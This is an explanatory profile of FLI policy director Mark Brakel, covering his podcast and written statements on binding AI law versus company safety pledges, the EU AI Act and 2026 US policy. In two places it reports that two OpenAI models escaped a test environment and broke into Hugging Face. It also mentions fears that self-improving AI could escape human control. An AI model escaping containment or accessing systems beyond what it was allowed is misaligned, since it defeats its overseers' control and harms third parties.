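# Mark Brakel's interviews and podcast appearances on AI policy

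## Who Mark Brakel is and where he has spoken

Mark Brakel is a former Dutch diplomat who directs policy work worldwide for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from artificial intelligence. He has worked on AI law since 2021, at first mainly in Brussels and other European capitals. In 2023 and 2026, he argued that governments need enforceable AI rules, which company promises cannot replace.

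Brakel came to AI policy from Middle East policy rather than technology. Brakel and Uuk's *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session from January 2022, says he studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis, then worked on Middle East policy in The Hague and at the Dutch embassy in Iraq. AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*, a speaker page for a Berlin event, adds that he contributed to an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis while in Iraq and once ran for the Dutch parliament. He has degrees in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford and in international relations from Johns Hopkins. His background shows in how he argues, as he talks more readily about how ministries and parliaments behave than about how AI models work.

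The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hired him in 2021 as one of its first two employees in the EU, along with Risto Uuk, a policy researcher. As director of European policy, Brakel's priorities were to strengthen the AI law then before the EU institutions and to win European support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He and Uuk explained these priorities in the *AMA* by saying that the EU law was the first from any major regulator and could set the path for others, and that autonomous weapons might be an early case of AI that countries would want to regulate together. By 2023 he was FLI's director of policy. *Mark Brakel*, FLI's staff biography of him, lists his current title as Global Director of Policy.

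Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FLI calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though it campaigns more than that label suggests, and has more than 35 full-time staff. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatories, according to FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The page also has FLI's policy papers on topics such as company liability and child safety.

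FLI's money comes from private donors, several of whom made their fortunes in technology. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to start its research grants, and has since founded his own AI company, xAI. The programmer Vitalik Buterin funded a $25 million grant programme announced in 2021, when FLI's endowment was $665.8 million. Fortune (2026) named FLI among the backers of LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety nonprofit. With such a large endowment, FLI is probably under little pressure to court the companies it wants regulated, but it is still an advocacy group and pays Brakel to advocate.

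### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and the AI Act

Most of what Brakel says in public relies on the distinction between binding rules and voluntary commitments. Binding rules are legal duties that a public authority can enforce, for example with fines, while voluntary commitments are promises by companies or governments that no authority can enforce.

An AI company that promises to hold back any new model that fails certain safety tests can rewrite that promise if it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company described the overhaul as a pragmatic response to a changed political and competitive landscape, and that the new version left it "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before". If the law required the tests, a company would have to persuade lawmakers to change it,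 and until they did, a regulator could fine the company for skipping a test.

The binding law that Brakel has followed most closely is the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024, with duties that apply in stages. The original proposal sorted AI systems into three levels, which Borella (2023) lists as unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. Brakel walked through the levels in a podcast interview of November 2023, with examples that make the scheme fairly easy to grasp:

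- Banned uses. A city may not run a social scoring system that takes ten points from a resident for crossing at a red light and hands some back for looking after an elderly relative. Subliminal manipulation is also on the list.
- High-risk uses. An employer may use AI to help choose whom to hire, and a utility may build it into critical infrastructure, but somebody has to show what data went into the system, what risks they see in it and what they have done about bias and other problems. Police use of biometric identification falls here too, although some people wanted a complete ban.
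- Everything else. The Act barely touches route-finding in Google Maps. Companies with low-risk products can follow voluntary guidance if they like. AI-generated text, images and voices need a label, and that is about all.

By the time of the interview, negotiators had narrowed the middle group, high-risk systems, to those that posed particularly severe risks in a listed sector. Brakel put the fines at 4% to 6% of annual turnover.

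The levels depend on what people use a system for. That works for a hiring tool, which has one job, but works badly for a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4, which can be used for many tasks (much of the 2023 debate called these "foundation models"). The same model can draft a poem and screen job applicants, so the proposal had no obvious level for it. In early 2022 the draft text suggested leaving such systems out of the law altogether, as Jones noted in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

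### Appearances since 2022

The record of Brakel's public statements is lopsided. One interview runs to nearly two hours, and several other items amount to a title or a biography. In order of date:

- 17 January 2022: an opinion piece in the Dutch newspaper Trouw, written with Otto Barten. Its headline translates roughly as "Given the dangers, the digital agenda in The Hague deserves more ambition". The record here is a pair of bibliographic entries in archived copies of an encyclopedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, one with the authors and date and the other with the headline and newspaper.
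- 31 January 2022: the *AMA* ("ask me anything") with Uuk, on a forum for people interested in effective altruism. The full text survives, but the two men did not sign their answers individually. One reply is clearly Brakel's, because it refers to the Netherlands as "my home country". Most of the others could be by either of them.
- March 2023: one quoted sentence in Politico Europe, on which AI systems the EU should regulate. The European Conservative reprinted it in an article based on Politico's reporting.
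- July 2023: a position paper for the last round of negotiations on the EU law, Brakel and Uuk's *AI Act Trilogue* (2023). A trilogue is the three-way bargaining between the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments.
- 2 November 2023: the FLI podcast, which Brakel recorded with the host Gus Docker on the second morning of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit and the Future of AI* (2023) came out on 17 November. It lasts 109 minutes, and a full machine-made transcript exists.
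- April 2025: a government-hosted AI conference in Singapore. SCAI's *Mark BRAKEL* (2025), an entry dated 26 April, lists him as a contributor. It consists of a short biography, with no remarks.
- Undated: a talk in Berlin on the Code of Practice, the document that companies may sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The AIDAQ page has a heading for the session and a biography, but nothing of what he said.
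- 28 September 2026: a written statement, in full, responding to a joint call by heads of state for control of the most advanced AI models.

In the last of these, a short statement titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), Brakel urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He welcomed a proposal by AI company chiefs for on-site inspectors as a good first step, but warned governments not to give the companies a liability shield in return. He also asked for investment in hardware verification, technology that might let China and the United States check each other's compliance with a future agreement. The phrase "independent, binding oversight" links the statement to his earlier interviews.

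His biographies mention many more appearances. The AIDAQ page says he has briefed the Bundestag's defence committee, the European Parliament and the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and that Politico, Fox News, BBC World, Der Spiegel and NRC Handelsblad have featured his views. It gives no dates or quotations, so these entries show that he was active but not what he argued. Readers could also easily mistake a colleague's appearance for his. FLI first appeared at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, but the speaker was Tegmark, by video link. Brakel also posts regular video updates on LinkedIn, which are probably a fuller running record of his views than the press quotations.

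### How far the record can be trusted

Any account of Brakel's views must rely heavily on the podcast, which FLI produces itself. Docker introduces him as "my colleague", and when they discuss weapons he asks what "we" are trying to prevent. He does ask sceptical questions, such as whether law will always arrive too late, whether AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors, and whether governments are rushing into rules before they understand the risks. When Brakel suggests that lawmakers could later loosen an over-strict law, Docker objects that regulations are difficult to get rid of. But he usually accepts the first or second answer and moves on, and he never asks who funds FLI or whether its own campaigns have had bad effects. An interviewer from a company that FLI criticises would have pushed harder on most of these points.

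Brakel was fairly open about his role and the limits of his expertise. Asked whether policy could keep pace with AI, he first said that he was the head of policy and would "obviously defend the role of policy". He said he was no expert on China, left a question about antitrust law to antitrust lawyers, and called the regulation of freely downloadable models possibly the toughest question in the field. These admissions are a modest reason to take him more seriously on EU law, where he claimed more knowledge and Docker treated him as an expert.

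The software that produced the Future of Life Institute transcript turned Brakel into "Mark Brockle", the EU AI Act into the "UAEI Act" and Jaan Tallinn into "young talent". Those errors are easy to correct, but others reverse the meaning. Brakel describes an audit as an independent third party checking a company against a set of metrics, and in the transcript these are metrics that the company "can influence". He almost certainly said "can't", since the point was independence from the company. A few minutes into the recording, he paraphrases a promise by Anthropic about models with a significant risk of misuse, and in the transcript the company both declines to release them and deploys them.

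The transcript also doesn't name the speakers. Every turn begins with the word "Speaker", and sometimes two turns run together. One block opens with a remark by Docker and ends with Brakel remembering the attitudes he met when he joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The FLI episode page helps a little, because its timestamps show where each topic starts (the EU AI Act takes up about twelve minutes, autonomous weapons about fourteen). Otherwise, readers have to work out who is talking from the context. The general line of an argument is safe to rely on, but a single striking word is worth checking against the audio.

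The recording predates the end of the summit, and in it Brakel passed on a rumour from that morning about which country might host a later one. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so his figures for fines and his account of who the Act would cover describe a draft.

The wording of a press quotation is probably accurate, but a reporter picked the sentence and an editor decided what to put around it. The European Conservative placed Brakel's line directly after the claim that activists "fear that no regulation could be harsh enough", but he asked only that the law cover other general-purpose systems as well as text generators.

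Brakel sometimes speaks for himself and sometimes for FLI. In the podcast he sometimes says which, offering a "personal view" on how autonomous weapons would shift power between large and small states, but speaking "from FLI's perspective" about AI models that should not spread. The 2023 position paper has his name on it, but it is an FLI document written as "we", so it is best read as an institutional position that he helped to write. The September 2026 statement is closer to his own voice, although FLI issued it and left in the erroneous phrase "OpenAI CEO OpenAI". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) came out on 18 November under the organisation's name alone. It covers a similar subject to his September statement, but the harsher language about Anthropic is FLI's.

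## Binding law or company promises

In autumn 2023 the main rival to binding law was the responsible scaling policy, a company's own promise to tie further training or release of its models to safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first one that September, and by the Bletchley Park summit some people were offering the idea as the realistic way to govern AI. Docker raised it about five minutes into the Future of Life Institute podcast. Brakel's reply contains most of his case for law:

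1. Putting "responsible" in front of "scaling" doesn't make a model safe. He agreed on this with the critics who had been mocking the phrase on Twitter.
2. Anthropic's commitment is still helpful. The company promises to hold a model back if outside checks find a significant risk of misuse, and that gives policymakers something to work from when they write rules.
3. It is also very narrow. Nothing in it obliges a company to register its model, and nothing settles who is liable if the model causes massive harm.
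4. Companies can't close these gaps through good intentions. They may care about safety, but they have to make a profit to stay afloat, so somebody has to enforce the same rules on all of them. He thought the companies would probably want that too.

He later returned to the fourth point, comparing AI companies to oil companies. He said people at Exxon or Shell may worry a great deal about climate change but can't change how those companies operate, and he saw no reason to expect AI companies' employees to have more influence. He advised people starting a career in AI safety to join a government or a university.

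The third point came from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), published just before the summit. It sorted governance proposals into those with binding standards and those without, and put Anthropic's policy in the second group. FLI then offered its own version, with the same four safety levels. A model would enter a level once either its computing power or its capabilities passed a threshold. Developers would register their training plans, undergo safety audits and prove to government-appointed experts that a system was safe, much as drug companies do. They would be liable for harm from any model above the lowest level, even if someone had stolen and altered it. FLI wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet these standards.

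The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because only a government can create a register or a liability rule. But the criticism applies to anyone who offers company policies in place of law, and people outside FLI shared it. That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and it also proposed that developers register with a regulator.

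Docker replied that a law might be better, but responsible scaling is what politics allows. Brakel answered that in February he would have laughed at anyone who predicted a government summit on AI safety by November, with more to follow. "I'm not sure if now is the time for pragmatism", he said. This is the weakest part of his case, because the summit showed that governments were paying attention but, as he said a few minutes later, created no hard law and no agency to enforce any. Within weeks, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving foundation models to company codes of conduct.

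### What the defenders of responsible scaling argued

The fullest defence came from the group that did most to develop the idea, an evaluation nonprofit then called ARC Evals and now METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. If tests show that a model could walk a would-be terrorist through making one, the developer has to make sure that users can't get that help and that thieves can't steal the model. If it can't keep users from getting the help, it doesn't deploy the model, even inside the company. If it can't prevent theft, it stops developing further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

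METR's best argument is that people who disagree about the danger can agree on this kind of policy. It requires a pause when tests show dangerous capabilities, as people who fear catastrophe want, but lets work continue until then, which suits people who think the fears are overblown. It also forces a company to say which capabilities its current safeguards couldn't handle, when it might otherwise talk only about caution in general. And it can start within months, so by the time lawmakers are ready, people will have tried the tests in practice and staff will know how to run them.

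Paul Christiano, a researcher who had supplied much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, went further in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. One commenter called this "wild" and put the reduction at about 1.25-fold, since even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His tenfold estimate therefore depends on governments enforcing the rules, which is what Brakel was asking for.

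METR also says on its page, "We don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It revised the paragraph containing that sentence a week before the podcast, after readers complained. Holden Karnofsky, another defender, began *We're not ready* (2023) by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. That is a reason to read him carefully, though the argument doesn't depend on him.

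The two sides were closer than the jokes on Twitter suggested. They disagreed about the burden of proof. METR would let development continue until tests showed danger, while FLI would stop it until developers showed safety. They also disagreed about how to handle reckless competitors. METR allowed a company to keep scaling if its rivals wouldn't stop, provided that it had first pushed hard for regulation and openly told its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. By including this exception, METR candidly conceded Brakel's fourth point.

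### Risk disclosure, liability and fines

Asked for his favourite regulatory tool, Brakel chose risk identification, a law requiring companies to work out what could go wrong with a system and publish the list. His example was Facebook, which he said knew that its newsfeed algorithm caused mental health problems among young women and girls but never told the public. He had the details slightly wrong. The internal research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 was mainly about Instagram, which Facebook owned, and it relied on teenage girls' accounts of their own feelings, so "caused" is too strong. Still, the public learned of the findings only because they were leaked.

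Brakel noted that companies already publish a little of this when their terms and conditions forbid using a model for political campaigns, but said they won't volunteer much more. He said that if he were a company's lawyer, the last thing he would want is a list of risks online, because it would show that the company knew about them and make it easier to sue.

Docker assumed that lawsuits were therefore the aim. Brakel thought there might not be any. He expected a company that has had to announce a danger publicly to want to keep its customers' trust and avoid a scandal, and so to tell its safety team "to work twice as hard". He ultimately wanted liability as well, but expected publicity to change behaviour first.

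This design is neat because the law only has to compel disclosure, and customers who can switch products supply much of the remaining pressure. It probably works best for harms that customers fear for themselves. The risk that a chatbot might help a stranger make a pathogen gives someone who uses it to write emails little reason to switch. Where AI has hurt identifiable people, lawsuits have followed without any disclosure law. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using the same consumer-protection approach as New Mexico's case against Meta.

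Brakel also thought that fines could matter if lawmakers tied them to a company's size. The figures he gave for the EU AI Act, 4% to 6% of turnover, were the main ones in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 99 of the final Act raised the maximum to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and lowered it to 3% or €15 million for most other breaches. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, the companies Brakel most wanted to reach. He was right that the fines could matter, since a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, but the maximum for these companies is lower than he said.

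### Objections to regulating AI

Docker spent much of the middle of the interview on reasons to doubt that regulation would help, first asking whether AI systems would have moved on by the time any law took effect. Brakel conceded that there is potentially a massive problem if dangerous AI arrives before the rules do, but said that is no reason to stop working on regulation. He argued more forcefully against waiting. When he joined FLI, he kept meeting safety researchers who planned to do research for a few years and call the government once systems became terribly dangerous. He found this "deeply frustrating" because a government can't set up a department or hire experts overnight. His answer is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that laws will arrive in time.

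If lawmakers start early, they may write bad rules before anyone understands the risks, and society may miss out on benefits. Brakel replied that "you can have your cake and eat it", and gave the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is hugely useful to biologists, and it didn't need the kind of scaling behind general-purpose models. Rules aimed at the riskiest systems would leave such narrow tools alone.

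That argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because general-purpose models have since become useful to science. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses a disproof of a long-standing conjecture in algebra that came from work with Anthropic's model Fable. Slowing such models may still be worth it, as Brakel also argued that a substantial risk of extinction justifies some delay. But a delay would now also hold back scientific work that AlphaFold can't do.

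Brakel said he worried "somewhat" about regulatory capture, where big companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. He compared AI with medicines. Anyone could once mix a potion and sell it as a cure for baldness. Licensing ended that and left fewer, larger sellers, which most people accept in exchange for drugs that work. The comparison includes this drawback, but it assumes that regulators can test AI about as well as they test drugs. METR, which designs AI tests, warned in 2023 that the science was very new and might not produce reliable tests.

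The industry's money has since gone largely into fighting AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin describe a campaign group, Leading the Future, that launched with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman to discourage it. By October 2026 the group was struggling, and organisations that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money.

Docker also complained that draft laws rely heavily on words like "reasonable" and "proportional". Brakel defended this vagueness as "constructive ambiguity". He argued that a very specific law would miss new kinds of risk, and lawmakers would have to start again. He added that most people follow a broad norm without a court forcing them to, so only a small minority would face enforcement.

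This is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said, because if most companies respect a norm without enforcement, their promises should be worth more than he allowed. He was also scathing about "evals" (safety evaluations) because the word was so loosely defined, and wanted audits against set metrics. The two positions are consistent only if the statute stays broad and technical standards specify the metrics.

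### Open-weight models and computing power

Brakel had fewer answers on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A company can train its model to refuse requests for bioweapon instructions, but once the model is public, somebody can retrain it to comply. He wanted restrictions on the most dangerous models, similar to the United States' limits on what nuclear physicists may share about building a bomb. He thought that most models would face no restrictions. Citing a paper by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, he also suggested that Meta promoted openness partly to get free work from outside developers.

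The politics have since moved against him. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so his point about motives has some force there. It explains less about Google and OpenAI, which still depend on selling access to closed models. The letter also makes a safety argument, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. That is true, but a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Chinese models now dominate the open-weight category, which is a bigger problem for Brakel because an American restriction would miss many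 of the models he worried about.

Brakel was more hopeful about limits on computing power. He said governments should first find out who had large amounts of it, which they didn't know at the time. Then they could discuss with manufacturers how to build advanced chips that someone can switch off remotely without seeing what they are computing. Docker objected that a gaming PC might one day be able to train a model as capable as GPT-4. Brakel accepted that compute limits wouldn't last, but defended them as a way to gain time for better laws. He pointed to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. It had sold to anyone who would pay until the American, Japanese and Dutch governments agreed on limits.

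### How the companies' promises have held up

The defenders of responsible scaling correctly predicted that the idea would spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. But Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, in the overhaul that Fortune later reported.

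Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify, and no company has offered to go first. This is close to Brakel's prediction that competition limits what a company can do about safety.

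FLI is an interested party. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, but FLI chose the indicators with its own aims in mind, and one of them is whether a company endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. The grades, which range from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, therefore partly measure agreement with FLI. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which has less of a stake, scored companies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. No company scored above 82%, and the centre also called for regulation.

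The index also suggests that publicity may achieve less than Brakel hopes, since a company can apparently be fairly open about the dangers of what it is building and still build it. Anthropic got its best mark, a B+, for sharing information, and its worst, a D+, for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Companies did keep some promises. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and only later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its models. Brakel's argument from the profit motive is therefore too simple if he means that companies never put principles ahead of profit. It fits the pause pledges better, since a company that kept one could have fallen behind its competitors.

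Anthropic's change of policy drew a public attack on 18 November 2026, a day before its shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of racing to build self-improving AI, which the statement warns could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety's announcement pointed to the pause commitments and said Anthropic had also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

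The signatories include people who rarely agree on AI, such as Thomas Wolf of the open-source company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Three of FLI's leaders and David Krueger, one of the index's graders, also signed. Brakel was not on the list that day. The statement is a campaign document timed for a share sale and offers little evidence of its own, but the charge about weakened pledges is well supported.

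Heidy Khlaaf disliked the change but did not think the original policy was worth saving. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said that Anthropic had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. She also said the change signaled that the company was "open for business".

### The US framework of 2026

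In the podcast, Brakel praised President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that week, but thought it was not enough on its own. It gave most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can't enforce anything. He said the country needed "actual enforceable law" and had to look to Congress for it.

In June 2026 another executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *The Many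 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice.

Brakel's distinction between binding rules and voluntary commitments doesn't fit this arrangement well. The framework was formally voluntary, but the government had shown that it could take a model off the market within days. That is more force than he expected from Washington without a new law, and it weakens the objection that governments can't keep up.

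It still lacks most of what Brakel wanted from a statute. Anthropic complained that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried officials, according to The Next Web. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the order. If Anthropic was right, the government had restricted one developer but not its competitor, which is not the level playing field Brakel had in mind. Congress could pass a law that sets the same published test for every company and lets companies challenge decisions in court. As of November, officials would not disclose how the framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

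## What he wanted from the EU AI Act and what became of it

The EU was already working on the AI Act when Brakel joined FLI in 2021. He mainly wanted the companies that make general-purpose models to carry the legal duties, because the smaller firms and public bodies that build on those models can't control them.

### The hospital's chatbot

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he illustrated the problem with the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to handle contact with patients. The original draft attached duties to uses of AI, so the hospital would have been responsible for everything the chatbot said, "even though you might not understand what application you have bought". OpenAI, which trained the model, would have had few duties or none.

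The hospital can test the chatbot, have a nurse check its answers or stop using it, but it can't change how OpenAI trained the model. Brakel's word "liable" is a bit imprecise, though, because the AI Act sets out who must document, test and monitor a system, and whom a regulator can fine. Other laws determine whether a patient gets compensation for bad advice, and the European Commission dropped its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

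In February 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed adding AI that generates text without human oversight to the high-risk list. Centre-right members objected that this would cover dozens of harmless activities, according to The European Conservative. Brakel thought the proposal was too narrow and wanted the law to cover other general-purpose systems too. "It's not great to just put text-making systems on the high-risk list", he told Politico (Volpicelli, 2023, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*).

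Brakel and Uuk turned the demand into proposed legal text in their July 2023 position paper for FLI. They wanted the law to cover systems that act as well as write, and mentioned chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules. Their main requests were:

- Know-your-customer checks, like those in finance. A model maker would ask business customers what they planned to do with its model, check on them regularly, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk.
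- Certification by outside auditors before release.
- No exemption by disclaimer. The member states' draft freed a model maker from its duties if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and it had no good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could have added a sentence to its terms and left the hospital with all the work.
- An independent EU body for AI, so that the law would not become a "paper tiger". Developers would tell it about planned releases, and vetted researchers would get access to advanced models.

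The hospital would have kept some duties under this plan, such as human oversight and tests specific to its own use of the chatbot.

Brakel and Uuk also argued that strict rules can help an industry grow. They cited commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. These figures show that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth or even most of the safety gain.

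### The case for regulating uses instead

Google and Microsoft lobbied to keep general-purpose AI off the high-risk list, according to research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Their side argued that risk comes from how people use a model. On this view, GPT-4 is harmless when it drafts a poem, so the law should regulate the hospital that gives it to patients.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy took up this argument and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. GZERO Media reported that developers would have to publish information about their safety tests, but would at first face no penalty for withholding it. One member of the European Parliament called the proposal "a declaration of war", while companies including Google, Apple, Ericsson and SAP signed a letter supporting it and warning against regulating AI "out of existence before they get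 a chance to scale".

The three governments' argument about uses had some merit, and Brakel and Uuk partly accepted it when they left some duties with the hospital. But some risks arise before a model has any customers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law that dealt only with applications would have given a regulator little basis for acting in that case.

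Brakel recorded the podcast before the three-country proposal and told Docker, prematurely, that the latest draft already put responsibility in the right place. In the July paper, however, he and Uuk had rejected self-regulation, setting out FLI's position that people's health, safety and rights need more protection than companies will provide if governments trust them to "self-police". In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for model makers after all.

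### Audits instead of "evals"

Brakel complained that the draft Act required third-party audits for very few applications. He wanted them for GPT-4 and its successors, and didn't want to leave them to the companies or to outside evaluators with no official status.

Brakel hoped the word "evals" would die "very quickly". He said anyone can evaluate a person's height and get the right number without measuring anything that matters. Docker pointed out that auditors would still need researchers to work out which tests reveal danger. Brakel agreed that this work was "super important". He was concerned about who has the power to make companies meet a standard and punish those that don't.

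In the audits described in the July paper, accredited auditors would test a model for dangerous capabilities, unethical behaviour and possible use as a weapon. They would certify the model only if the developer could show that it had adequately reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained.

Brakel took the idea of an audit from finance, which is a less reassuring model than he made it sound. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, yet they signed off the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. AI auditors would start with much weaker standards. If the companies they audited chose and paid them, they would have the same reason to go easy on a client.

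### What the law now asks of model makers

The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every maker must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of open-weight models can skip some of the paperwork.

The Act places heavier duties on the makers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. These makers must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

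| What Brakel asked for in 2023 | What the law provides in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal duties for model makers | Yes, with more for the most powerful models |
| Know-your-customer checks | No general duty |
| An outside audit before release | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| No exemption by disclaimer | Largely yes, as ruling out high-risk uses doesn't cancel the general-purpose duties |
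| An independent EU body | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Rules for AI that EU firms export | No |

The Act divides the responsibility that Brakel wanted to put mainly on the model maker. The hospital is better off than in his example, because OpenAI has to give it usable information about the model. If that information is inadequate, a firm that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office. But the hospital still has to tell patients that they are talking to a machine, and if it used the chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would take on the duties for a high-risk system.

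The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed.

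The result looks a little like what France, Germany and Italy had proposed, except that a regulator can fine companies that break the underlying rules. The Code also partly provides for the audits Brakel wanted. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is generous, because the company initially judges whether it has looked hard enough.

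Judging by his 2023 demands, Brakel would probably welcome the duties and find the audits too weak.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

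The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, had found the office very cooperative during the previous year. But he wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or complied in another way. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

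This is progress by Brakel's standards, because a public authority can now enforce the rules. But a request for information is a mild use of these powers. The Commission still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves formal measures for cases where those aren't enough.

The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. After the Hugging Face break-in, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and called on the office to use its powers more actively. Brakel and Uuk's fear of a paper tiger was reasonable, and it is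 too early to say that the EU has avoided one.

### Exports, military AI and lobbying

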